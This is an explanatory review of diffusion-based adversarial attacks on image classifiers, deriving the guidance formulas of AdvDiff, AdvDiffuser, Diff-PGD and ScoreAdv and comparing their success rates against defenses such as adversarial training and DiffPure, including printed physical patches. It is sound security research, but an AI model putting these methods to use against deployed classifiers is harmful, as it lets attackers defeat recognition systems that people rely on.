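# Guiding diffusion models to generate images that classifiers get wrong

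## What is an adversarial image, and how does a diffusion model make pictures?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a database of photographs in 1,000 object classes. An adversarial example is a picture designed so that a classifier mislabels it while people still recognize what it shows. The classifier under attack is called the victim. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker chooses one wrong label, called the target label, in advance.

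Since 2023, researchers have increasingly made adversarial images with diffusion models, the type of image generator behind Stable Diffusion. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists eighteen papers that use these models to attack image classifiers. To follow those papers, a reader needs to know what counts as a success, which is not fully settled, and the few formulas by which a diffusion model turns noise into a picture.

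### Small pixel budgets

The classic attack starts from a photograph that the victim classifier labels correctly and changes every pixel a little, within a budget. A common budget is 8/255, which means that no colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) used this budget for the older attacks in its comparison. The attacker computes the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to move each value to make the correct label less probable. The attacker then moves every value a small step in that direction and clips any change that exceeds the budget.

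Changes this small are enough because their effects add up. Suppose the victim's score is roughly linear in the pixels, $s(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b$. Moving each of the $n$ values by $\varepsilon$, up or down to match the sign of its weight, shifts the score by an amount that grows with $\varepsilon n$. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528.

The budget guarantees the label without anyone checking it, because a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog if no pixel has changed visibly. But the budget also helps the defender. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard defenses: smoothing the image before classifying it, training the classifier on attacks with the same budget (adversarial training), or proving mathematically that no change within the budget can alter the output. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Repainting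 the wall behind a sofa changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, yet nobody would find the photograph odd. Conversely, *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that attacks within a small budget can still leave visible grain.

Unrestricted adversarial examples drop the budget. Something else must then vouch for the label.

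### Two definitions

For images made from scratch, Dai and colleagues define the set

$$A_{\text{UAE}} = \{\,x \in \mathcal{G}(z_{\text{adv}}, y) \mid y \neq f(x)\,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is an image generator, $y$ is the class that the attacker requests from it, $z_{\text{adv}}$ is the input that the attacker has chosen or altered, and $f$ is the classifier under attack. The formula doesn't include what a person would see in the image. If the attacker requests a mushroom, pushes the generator toward "teapot" and gets a clear picture of a teapot, the picture belongs to the set, even though the classifier is right to output "teapot". Dai and colleagues therefore add in words that viewers must still see class $y$, and they call cases like the teapot flipped labels. A high success rate can include many flipped labels, as well as images too distorted to show anything.

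The other definition covers altered photographs. Fazlija and colleagues start from a photograph $x$ with exactly one correct label, which the victim gets right, and a changed version $x'$. The change may be anything that a pixel budget does not characterise. Three conditions must hold:

- Most human annotators give $x'$ the same label as $x$.
- The victim gives $x'$ a different label from theirs.
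- People's average rating of how modified the altered images look differs from their average rating of untouched ones by no more than a tolerance $\Delta$, which the researchers set at 0.2 in their own analysis.

The last condition compares the altered pictures with the collection they came from, not with an ideal of photographic realism. ImageNet is full of old, badly lit, low-resolution pictures, so an altered image with the same flaws passes. The definition also allows a limit on how far the attacker may move a compressed code of the image, since the pixels can still change by any amount. It deliberately excludes images that have no original.

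Under both definitions, an adversarial image is one that a person labels correctly and the classifier labels wrongly, with no limit on how much its pixel values may change. The second definition also requires that a person not notice the tampering.

### The search through a GAN

Making such images from scratch predates diffusion models. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, whose generator turns a random vector $z$ and a class into a picture in a single pass. They fixed the class, say the digit 3, and searched over $z$ for a picture that the victim classifier labelled as something else. The search minimised a sum of three terms. The first was $-\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$, which falls as the victim's confidence in the wrong label rises. The second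 penalised distance between $z$ and a random starting point, since otherwise the search might end at the same picture every time. The third favoured pictures that an auxiliary classifier, trained alongside the GAN, still assigned to the chosen class. Five crowd workers then labelled each finished image, and the majority decided what it showed.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 86.6% and 88.8% of the images made against two provably robust classifiers succeeded by that test. For the second classifier, there was a proof that no attack with a pixel budget of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could succeed on more than 5.8% of the digits. The result doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns a different kind of attack. When workers saw an image made against the first classifier beside a genuine digit, they identified the synthetic one 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.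 For a pixel attack with a budget large enough to succeed about as often, they did so 92.9% of the time. Other classifiers still labelled between 77% and 95% of the generated images correctly. A follow-up, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), reported that ordinary adversarial training quickly stopped the attack, because the GAN stays fixed while the classifier learns to handle the region that the search explores.

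### From noise to picture

A diffusion model builds its picture in many small steps, and an attacker can interfere at each of them. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, and goes by the initials DDPM. It begins with the reverse of what one wants, namely ruining pictures. Take a clean image $x_0$ and mix in random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian distribution:

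$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. It is the product of the factors $\alpha_s = 1-\beta_s$ up to step $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the small noise variance that step $s$ adds. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta$ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which leaves less than one percent of the picture's amplitude at the end.

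A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to recover the noise. Training consists of drawing an image, a step $t$ and some noise, mixing them as above, and adjusting the network to reduce the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$. That is all the training there is. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise $x_T$ (the initial noise) and repeats the denoising step

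$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

where $z$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. The step removes a bit of the predicted noise, rescales, and adds a smaller amount of new noise, except at the very end.

Since the network predicts the noise, one can solve the mixing formula for the picture at any moment. With $\epsilon_\theta$ as shorthand for the current prediction, the result is

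$$\hat x_0 = \bigl(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta\bigr)\big/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

This is the clean-image estimate, the model's one-step prediction of the finished image. It tends to be blurry early in sampling. It matters for attacks because a victim classifier trained only on clean photographs gives more meaningful output for this estimate than for a half-noised image.

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, built a faster sampler, DDIM, around the same estimate. (Their $\alpha_t$ is what DDPM writes as $\bar\alpha_t$.) The network needs no retraining. Only the update changes:

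$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sigma_t z + \epsilon_\theta\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}.$$

At each step, the sampler estimates the clean image, then mixes noise back in at the slightly lower level of the next step. When $\sigma_t = 0$, this process is not random, so the initial noise alone determines the final picture. The sampler can also skip most steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, 50 steps gave an FID of 4.67, compared with 4.04 for the full 1,000 (FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better).

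For example, take one pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a sampler that uses a few large steps, with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.36$ before the step and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.64$ after it. The weight on the picture, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$, then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while the weight on the noise, $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}$, falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The pixel's current value is 0.92, and the network predicts noise of 1.0.

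- The clean-image estimate is $(0.92 - 0.8 \times 1.0)/0.6 = 0.2$.
- The deterministic DDIM step gives $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 1.0 = 0.76$.

The pixel has moved part of the way from 0.92 toward 0.2. With the same numbers, the DDPM update draws the new value at random, with a mean and standard deviation of about 0.50 each, if it uses the smaller of the two noise settings that Ho and colleagues tried.

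Doing this for every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore moved the process into a compressed space in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ shrinks the image to a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, the diffusion model adds and removes noise there, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the final latent into pixels in one pass. At a downsampling factor of 8, a 512 by 512 image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. The formulas stay the same, with latents in place of pixels. Stable Diffusion, the open model that many of the attacks use, works this way.

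The text prompt enters the network through cross-attention. At each position in the latent, the network computes a weight for every word of the prompt, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})$, where $Q$ comes from the image features, $K$ comes from the words, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The weights for one word, arranged as an image, form a cross-attention map, which shows the regions that respond to that word. Self-attention maps are computed the same way, except that $Q$ and $K$ both come from image features, and they reflect the image's layout.

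### Steering the steps

So far nothing tells an unconditional model what to draw. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered it with a classifier. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. To get an image of class $y$, one multiplies that Gaussian by the classifier's probability $p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$. If the logarithm of this probability is close to linear over the short distance of one step, the product is again a Gaussian with the same variance, and only its mean has moved:

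$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y \mid x_t).$$

The scale $s$ sets how hard to push. (Dai and colleagues restate the formula without $\Sigma$, so the same value of $s$ means a different push there.)

For DDIM, the gradient modifies the noise prediction instead, as $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla\log p_\phi(y \mid x_t)$. In the example above, a gradient of 0.25 lowers the predicted noise from 1.0 to 0.8. This raises the clean-image estimate to 0.47 and gives the pixel a value of 0.85 instead of 0.76, a shift in the direction that makes class $y$ more probable.

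Classifier guidance makes the generated images more convincing examples of the class but less varied. It also needs a classifier trained on noisy images at every noise level, so an ordinary pretrained classifier generally will not work.

Researchers have noticed the resemblance to an attack. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) uses the name "adversarial gradient" for the classifier term in ordinary guidance. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) worried that guided images might score well on classifier-based measures simply because guidance attacks classifiers. Dhariwal and Nichol, however, reported that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. Both can be right, because Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier was trained on noisy images and they guided toward the class they wanted the picture to show. The same formula becomes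 adversarial guidance when it steers the image toward a wrong label from a victim classifier.

Ho and Salimans's own method does without the classifier. During training they blank out the class label at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with the label, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid y)$, and without it, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \emptyset)$. Sampling exaggerates the difference:

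$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \emptyset) + w\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \emptyset)\bigr).$$

With predictions of 1.0 and 0.7 and $w = 2$, the guided value is 1.3. Dai and colleagues introduce classifier-free guidance in this form. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \emptyset)$, where the same amount of guidance has $w = 1$. The pseudocode in *AdvDiff* follows them, so interpreting a reported scale requires knowing which convention it uses. Text-to-image models use the same method with a prompt in place of the class and an empty prompt in place of the blank. Classifier-free guidance uses no classifier's gradient, so it can keep a picture in its true class while an attacker uses a separate gradient to make the victim misclassify it.

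### Running the sampler backwards

To alter an existing photograph, an attacker first needs the latent from which the diffusion model would reproduce it. Adding random noise will not find it, because the way back is random too. The deterministic sampler offers a way, since one can run it in reverse, a procedure known as DDIM inversion. In the notation above, the formula that *MDP* (2023) gives for it is

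$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat x_0(x_t) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

An exact reversal would need the noise that the network predicts at $x_{t+1}$, but $x_{t+1}$ is the latent being computed. *DIA* (2025) explains that inversion uses the prediction at the current latent instead. If the network predicts 0.95 for the pixel at 0.76, rather than the 1.0 it predicted at 0.92, inversion takes the pixel back to about 0.90 instead of 0.92. These errors carry forward from step to step, but they shrink as the steps get finer. In the DDIM paper, Song and colleagues encoded and decoded CIFAR-10 images and found a mean squared error per value of 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000.

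Those tests used no guidance. Classifier-free guidance makes the reconstruction drift further because the guidance scale amplifies the errors, as *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes. The usual remedy, null-text inversion by Mokady and colleagues, adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt at each step until the reconstruction closely matches the photograph. *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that this requires storing nearly 3 million extra numbers per image for 50 steps.

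### What the attacker can see, and how papers keep score

How hard an attack is depends on how much access the attacker has to the victim classifier. Chen and colleagues distinguish the usual three cases. With white-box access, the attacker has the victim's parameters and can compute its gradients directly. With query access, the attacker sees only the victim's outputs, typically the probabilities for each label, and must send many images to either estimate the gradient or search at random. With no access, the attacker builds the image against a surrogate, a classifier whose gradients are available, and hopes that the victim makes the same mistake, which is called a transfer attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed sensibly record the number of queries separately, because an attack that needs ten queries is a different threat from one that needs ten thousand.

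The attack success rate is the share of generated images that the classifier gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, gives the target label. Some papers, such as Chen and colleagues', instead report the classifier's accuracy after the attack. The two do not simply add up to 100%, because some errors are not caused by the attack. One classifier they tested labelled 92.7% of the images correctly before any attack, so it already got 7.3% wrong.

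The most common measure of image quality is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. It compares two sets of images by running both through a network called Inception-v3 and measuring the distance between the statistics of the resulting features. Lower values are better. FID depends heavily on which images are used and how many, so scores are comparable only within one paper's set-up. For example, a guided model from Dhariwal and Nichol reached 4.59 on ImageNet, while the 1,000 unmodified photographs in Chen and colleagues' tests score 57.8.

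The Inception Score needs no reference set. It is high when a classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the whole set covers many classes, but it does not reward variety within a class. LPIPS is a learned distance between two images, meant to match human perception, with lower values for more similar images. It suits altered photographs, which can be compared with their originals, but it cannot score an image made from scratch in the same way because that image has no original.

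## How does a classifier's gradient steer denoising toward a wrong label?

AdvDiff combines two kinds of guidance in one sampler. Classifier-free guidance pulls the image toward the class the attacker requests, such as "mushroom", while the victim classifier's gradient pulls it toward the target label. The attacker needs white-box access to the victim but doesn't have to train anything, because an existing class-conditional diffusion model generates the images. Dai and colleagues posted the method in July 2023 and published it at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024.

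### The push in one denoising step

Suppose the sampler has reached the noisy image $x_t$. An ordinary DDPM step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, and classifier-free guidance toward the true class $y$ has already shaped that mean. The attacker would like a draw to which the victim $f$ also tends to give the target label $y_a$. By Bayes' rule, such draws have the distribution

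$$p(x^*_{t-1}\mid x_t,y_a)=\frac{p_f(y_a\mid x^*_{t-1})\;p(x^*_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_f(y_a\mid x_t)}.$$

The denominator does not depend on the new image, so it only rescales the result. The logarithm of the rest is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{\lVert x^*_{t-1}-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\log p_f(y_a\mid x^*_{t-1}).$$

The second term has no simple form because a neural network computes it. But one step lands only a short distance from $\mu$, so a first-order expansion is accurate enough: $\log p_f(y_a\mid x^*_{t-1})\approx\log p_f(y_a\mid\mu)+(x^*_{t-1}-\mu)^{\top}g$, where $g$ is the gradient at $\mu$. Substituting this and completing the square gives $-\lVert x^*_{t-1}-\mu-\sigma_t^2 g\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2$, which is the exponent of a Gaussian with the original variance and a mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$.

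So far this is Dhariwal and Nichol's argument with a wrong label in place of the right one. Dai and colleagues add a scale $s$ and compute the gradient at the image that the sampler has just drawn, rather than at the mean, because the two are close. The update is then

$$x^*_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,g,$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the target label's log-probability at the drawn image $x_{t-1}$.

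For example, if a pixel on a scale from −1 to 1 has a gradient of 5, the step variance is 0.01 and $s=0.7$ (the value in the ImageNet experiments), the pixel shifts by $0.01\times0.7\times5=0.035$. This is about 4.5 of the 255 colour levels, and about a third of the standard deviation of the random noise added in that step (0.1). A single shift of this size would hardly matter, but the attack works by repeating it over many steps, each time in the direction that favours the target label.

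The formula multiplies the classifier's gradient by the variance, so the push is small where the diffusion model leaves the next value little room to vary. Bayes' rule gives a scale of $s=1$. Using any other value amounts to raising the victim's probability to the power $s$ before multiplying it by the diffusion model's probability.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the classic pixel attack, uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves every value by the same amount. AdvDiff also uses the gradient's size, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.5 would move by 0.0035, a tenth as far as the pixel in the earlier example. Dai and colleagues argue that earlier diffusion attacks lost image quality because they inserted PGD steps into the sampler.

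### A sampler without variance

With a deterministic DDIM sampler $\sigma_t$ is zero, and the push vanishes. This is no side case, because Dai and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments on a latent diffusion model with 200 DDIM steps. There they alter the predicted noise instead:

$$\hat\epsilon_t=\tilde\epsilon_t-g_t\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t},$$

where $\tilde\epsilon_t$ is the classifier-free prediction for the true class and $g_t$ is the gradient of the target label's log-probability at $x_t$. Putting $\hat\epsilon_t$ into the DDIM update and collecting terms shows that the next value shifts by $C$ times the gradient, with

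$$C=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right).$$

This factor replaces the variance. It is 0.37 for a very coarse step, from $\bar\alpha = 0.36$ to $0.64$. For a fine step, from 0.36 to 0.37, it is 0.014, roughly half the noise variance $\beta$ that DDPM assigns to the same step (0.027). A gradient of 5 would shift the value by 0.07 in the fine step.

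Dai and colleagues note that the attacker can replace $C$ with the scale $s$. Their pseudocode for DDIM lists $s$ as an input but omits it from the line that changes the noise prediction. A scale of 0.7 therefore may not give the same strength in the two samplers, and anyone reproducing the ImageNet results would need to check the code. The formulas also apply the classifier directly to $x_t$, although in a latent diffusion model a decoder must first convert the latent into pixels.

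### Changing the initial noise

AdvDiff's second device acts between complete runs of the sampler. Once a run has produced a finished image $x_0$, the attacker computes the gradient $g_0$ of the target label's log-probability on that image and adds it, suitably scaled, to the noise from which the run started:

$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,g_0.$$

The factor $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of fully noised images, which is close to 1, and $a$ is a second scaling factor. With $a=0.5$, as on ImageNet, a gradient entry of 0.2 moves the corresponding entry of the initial noise by about 0.1.

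The whole algorithm goes as follows.

1. Choose the true class $y$ and the target label $y_a$, and draw the initial noise $x_T$.
2. At each denoising step, predict the noise with classifier-free guidance toward $y$ and take an ordinary step. Then add the victim's gradient for $y_a$.
3. When the image is finished, classify it. If the victim outputs $y_a$, keep the image.
4. Add the gradient on the finished image to $x_T$ and start again from step 2, for $N$ rounds in all.

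The researchers set $N$ to 10 on MNIST and 5 on ImageNet. The pseudocode runs every round, even after a success, and returns an image if any round succeeded. If the experiments followed it, a reported success means at least one of up to ten attempts worked, and one ImageNet example took 1,000 denoising steps.

More rounds raise the success rate but disturb the distribution of the initial noise, which lowers image quality. Dai and colleagues found that the guidance during denoising was already enough for a high success rate and recommend a small $N$. They also show that images take on noisy textures at $s=10$ and can turn into noise at $a=10$, both of which are far too large.

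### How often the victim is wrong

On MNIST, 94.2% of AdvDiff's digits fooled an ordinary LeNet-5 classifier, and 92.1% fooled an ordinary ResNet-18. PGD's success rate was over 99% on both. After the classifiers were adversarially trained on PGD images, PGD's success rate fell to 25.6% on LeNet-5 and 20.8% on ResNet-18, while AdvDiff's fell to 88.6% and 86.5%.

These rates still include some flipped labels. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look at 50 AdvDiff digits each and mark any that showed the wrong digit. The participants did so in 102 of the 1,000 judgements. If the digits were typical, about a tenth of the output should not count as adversarial. The researchers did not run this check on ImageNet.

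Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on AdvDiff's own digits, using 1,000 per class. Its accuracy under a new AdvDiff attack rose from 7.9% to 32.6%, compared with 13.5% after ordinary PGD training. This gain was much smaller than the one PGD training gives against PGD attacks, where accuracy reached 79.2%. Their explanation is that a generator can start from endlessly many noise arrays, so no finite set of examples covers what it can produce.

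The ImageNet experiments use a targeted and an untargeted version. The untargeted one replaces the gradient with $-\nabla\log p_f(y\mid x_{t-1})$, which pushes the image away from the true label instead of toward a chosen wrong one. The table gives success rates in percent for images generated using ResNet-50's gradient, next to those for AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks, with a budget of 8/255. Any wrong label counts as a success, even for the targeted version. DiffPure is a defense that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. The last four columns show transfer attacks, where images are tested on a different model from the one used to generate them.

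| Attack | ResNet-50 | After adversarial training | With DiffPure | ResNet-152 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | BEiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1 | 56.2 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 9.3 | 45.3 |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8 | 92.4 | 41.6 | 20.5 | 14.9 | 17.8 | 78.8 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5 | 94.5 | 75.2 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 81.5 |

AdvDiff almost always fools the model whose gradient it uses, but it is less successful against other models. The targeted version does worse than AutoAttack on both convolutional networks, ResNet-152 and Inception v3, and worse than the older GAN search, rebuilt on the generator BigGAN, on every transfer model in the table except BEiT. The BEiT results are hard to interpret because BEiT may misclassify many generated images even without an attack. AutoAttack also started from generated images here, and it reached 45.3% on BEiT but only 9.3%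 on ViT-B.

The untargeted version transfers much better, with an average success rate of 68.9% across eight defenses, compared with 36.8% for the targeted version and 30.7% for AutoAttack. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to decision boundaries, saying that the region labeled "teapot" varies between networks, while the directions that lead out of the true class are more similar.

The formulas suggest a further reason. The gradient of $\log p_f(y_a)$ with respect to the target's raw score is $1-p_f(y_a)$, so the targeted push fades as the victim's probability for the target approaches 1. The untargeted push on the true label's score has strength $1-p_f(y)$. It starts weak and is strongest once the victim misclassifies the image, which carries the image well past the surrogate's boundary. This would also explain why the untargeted images look worse.

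### How far the theory reaches

Dai and colleagues present their derivation as the theoretical support that GAN attacks and PGD-style diffusion attacks lack. The algebra is sound for a single step. It assumes, though, that $p_f(y_a\mid x_t)$ is a meaningful probability for a noisy image. For the steps to add up to a sample from "pictures of $y$ that the victim labels $y_a$", the quantity at each noise level should be

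$$p(y_a\mid x_t)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_f(y_a\mid x_0)\mid x_t\bigr],$$

the victim's probability averaged over all the clean pictures that $x_t$ could still become. Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier approximates this average. AdvDiff uses an ordinary ResNet-50, whose output on a half-noised mushroom need not be anywhere near it.

In the paper's ablation, guidance early in sampling had little effect. Dai and colleagues explain that the victim classifier cannot classify such noisy inputs, and they suggest using a separately trained classifier in future work. The supplement gives a guidance range of (0, 0.5] for MNIST and (0, 0.2] for ImageNet, which most likely means that guidance ran only in the last half of the steps for MNIST and the last fifth for ImageNet.

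The guidance formula scales the classifier's gradient by the variance of each denoising step. In the usual DDPM schedule, the first steps have up to 200 times the variance of the last ones, so the formula gives the gradient the most weight in the steps where an ordinary classifier's gradient is least informative.

The justification for changing the initial noise is weaker still. It expands the victim classifier's log-probability around the finished image $x_0$ and evaluates the expansion at $x_T$, which is nearly pure noise and too far from $x_0$ for the approximation to be reliable. Computing the exact gradient with respect to the noise would require backpropagating through every denoising step. AdvDiff instead computes the gradient at the finished image and adds it to the noise pixel by pixel. This heuristic may work because patterns in the initial noise partly survive into the image.

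The derivation doesn't guarantee that a person would label the image $y$. Whether classifier-free guidance keeps the image in class $y$ depends on the balance between the two guidance scales. The success rates are good evidence that the method works, but they don't show that it works for the reason given in the proof. Guidance applied only to late, nearly clean images would also succeed if it merely added small features of the target class.

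### Giving the classifier a cleaner picture

One remedy is to run the classifier on a denoised image. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) perturbs the diffusion model's predicted images during sampling and uses the altered predictions to steer the remaining steps. The victim classifier then receives images closer to its training data. Dai and colleagues classify this perturbation as a PGD step, so in their terms AdvDiffuser uses a worse update even though it improves the classifier's input.

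AdvDiffuser can also start from a reference photograph. It computes a class activation map to find the regions that most support the classifier's label, then preserves those regions and perturbs the less important ones. For example, a dog's face would stay the same while the grass around it changed. This protects the label more directly than class guidance does, because the defining parts of the object come from a real picture.

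Chen, Gao and colleagues report success rates near 100% against the most robust models on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers that resist attacks limited to small changes. A high rank is weak evidence of resistance to larger changes, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. Dai and colleagues, using their own implementation of AdvDiffuser, measured success rates of 95.4% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 90.6% on an adversarially trained one, both slightly below AdvDiff's.

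Diff-PGD goes further and keeps a pixel budget. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, start from a photograph and run PGD on it, but place a diffusion model between the photograph and the classifier. Each iteration adds a little noise to the current image and removes it with $K$ denoising steps, a procedure called SDEdit. The victim classifies the cleaned copy, and its gradient travels back through the $K$ steps to the image itself:

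$$x^{i+1}=\mathcal{P}_{\varepsilon}\Bigl[x^{i}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^{i}}\,\ell\bigl(f(\mathrm{SDEdit}(x^{i},K)),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The loss $\ell$ is high when the victim fails to predict the true label $y$. The formal projection in Diff-PGD is $\mathcal{P}_\varepsilon$, which clips the total change to the budget. The diffusion model acts inside the gradient, not as a separate projection onto natural images. A pattern that SDEdit would remove receives no gradient, so the attack favours changes that survive denoising.

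The main experiments used a budget of 16/255, a step size $\eta$ of 2/255, and ten iterations with $K=3$ out of 50 DDIM steps. Ten steps could move a value by 20/255, so clipping is needed to enforce the budget. The procedure produces a perturbed photograph, which stays within the budget, and a cleaned copy of it, which looks more natural and is still misclassified.

Xue and colleagues then placed a purifier of the same general kind in front of ResNet-50. Diff-PGD's perturbed photographs succeeded 88% of the time and its cleaned copies 72%, compared with 35% for ordinary PGD images. This test favours the method because Diff-PGD optimises its images through very similar noising and denoising. On four other classifiers with the same purifier, the two kinds of Diff-PGD image succeeded between 28% and 38% of the time, compared with 17% to 26% for PGD.

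Xue and colleagues used the same idea to make printed patches. They turned a picture of an apple into a patch that made a classifier mislabel a computer mouse, and a picture of a cat into one that made it label a backpack "Yorkshire terrier". They photographed the printed patches with a phone. These two demonstrations don't measure a success rate, but they show that a patch made this way can still mislead a classifier after being printed and photographed.

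### ScoreAdv

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses AdvDiff's update unchanged for classifiers, with $s=0.3$, and keeps the feedback into the initial noise, for three rounds. It adds an optional reference image through a saliency map called ScoreCAM. To build the map, the method masks the reference image with the activations of each of the victim's feature channels and runs the victim on each masked image. Channels whose masked images score high for the true class get more weight in the final map $m$.

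At every step, the sampler noises the reference image to the current level and blends it in:

$$x_{t-1}=(1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1}+m\odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}.$$

Here $\tilde x_{t-1}$ is the image after the adversarial push, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where $m=0.9$, a push of 0.035 shrinks to 0.0035, and nine-tenths of the value comes from the reference. As in AdvDiffuser, the attack can change the background more than the object.

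Huang and Tang also extend the update to face recognition, where they compute the gradient on the clean-image estimate because the target model was trained on clean images. ImageNet classifiers are also trained on clean images, yet the formula for them still uses the noisy image. Huang and Tang apply the gradient only in the final part of sampling, and find that starting earlier makes the attack succeed more often but can degrade the image.

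ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 on 97.6% of 1,000 ImageNet samples, compared with 92.1% for AdvDiff. The evidence that its images also transfer better to other classifiers is modest. When images made to fool ResNet-50 were tested on nine other classifiers, ScoreAdv's average success rate was 51.2% and AdvDiff's was 49.7%. The lead is larger when the images are made to fool VGG-19 instead, at 50.9% to 43.7%, but about 70% of that gap comes from two of the nine models, both MLP-Mixers (networks without convolution or attention).

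Dai and colleagues reported that the targeted version of AdvDiff, built on ResNet-50, fooled Inception v3 14.9% of the time and ViT-B 17.8%, but Huang and Tang measured 47.2% and 40.4%. The later figures are close to the original paper's untargeted results (42.7% and 36.0%), although Huang and Tang describe their comparison as one of targeted attacks. DiffPure cut AdvDiff's success by 58 points in the original tests on ResNet-50 and by 20 points in the later ones on Inception v3. Different diffusion models, victim classifiers and settings could account for some of these differences. Since results can shift by 30 points from one paper to another, a lead of one or two points within a paper is weak evidence that one method is better.

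### The same push from a product of distributions

AdvDiff starts from a class and adds a classifier. One can also start from the older problem of altering a given photograph and arrive at nearly the same update. In that problem the attacker minimises a weighted sum of two terms, the distance from the photograph $x_{\text{ori}}$ and the victim's loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the target label. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, turn each term into a probability distribution and multiply the two:

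$$p_{\text{adv}}(x\mid x_{\text{ori}},y_a)\;\propto\;p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y_a)\;p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid x_{\text{ori}}),\qquad p_{\text{vic}}\propto e^{-c\,\mathcal{L}(x,y_a)}.$$

The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ favours images that the classifier gives the target label, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly. The distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ favours images that resemble the photograph. With squared pixel distance, $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a Gaussian centred on the photograph, and Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling from the product of the two distributions then matches a noisy version of the usual optimisation. The new form is useful because it allows a better choice of $p_{\text{dis}}$ than a Gaussian. For ImageNet they use a diffusion model fine-tuned on the one photograph, so an image counts as similar if that model could plausibly generate it.

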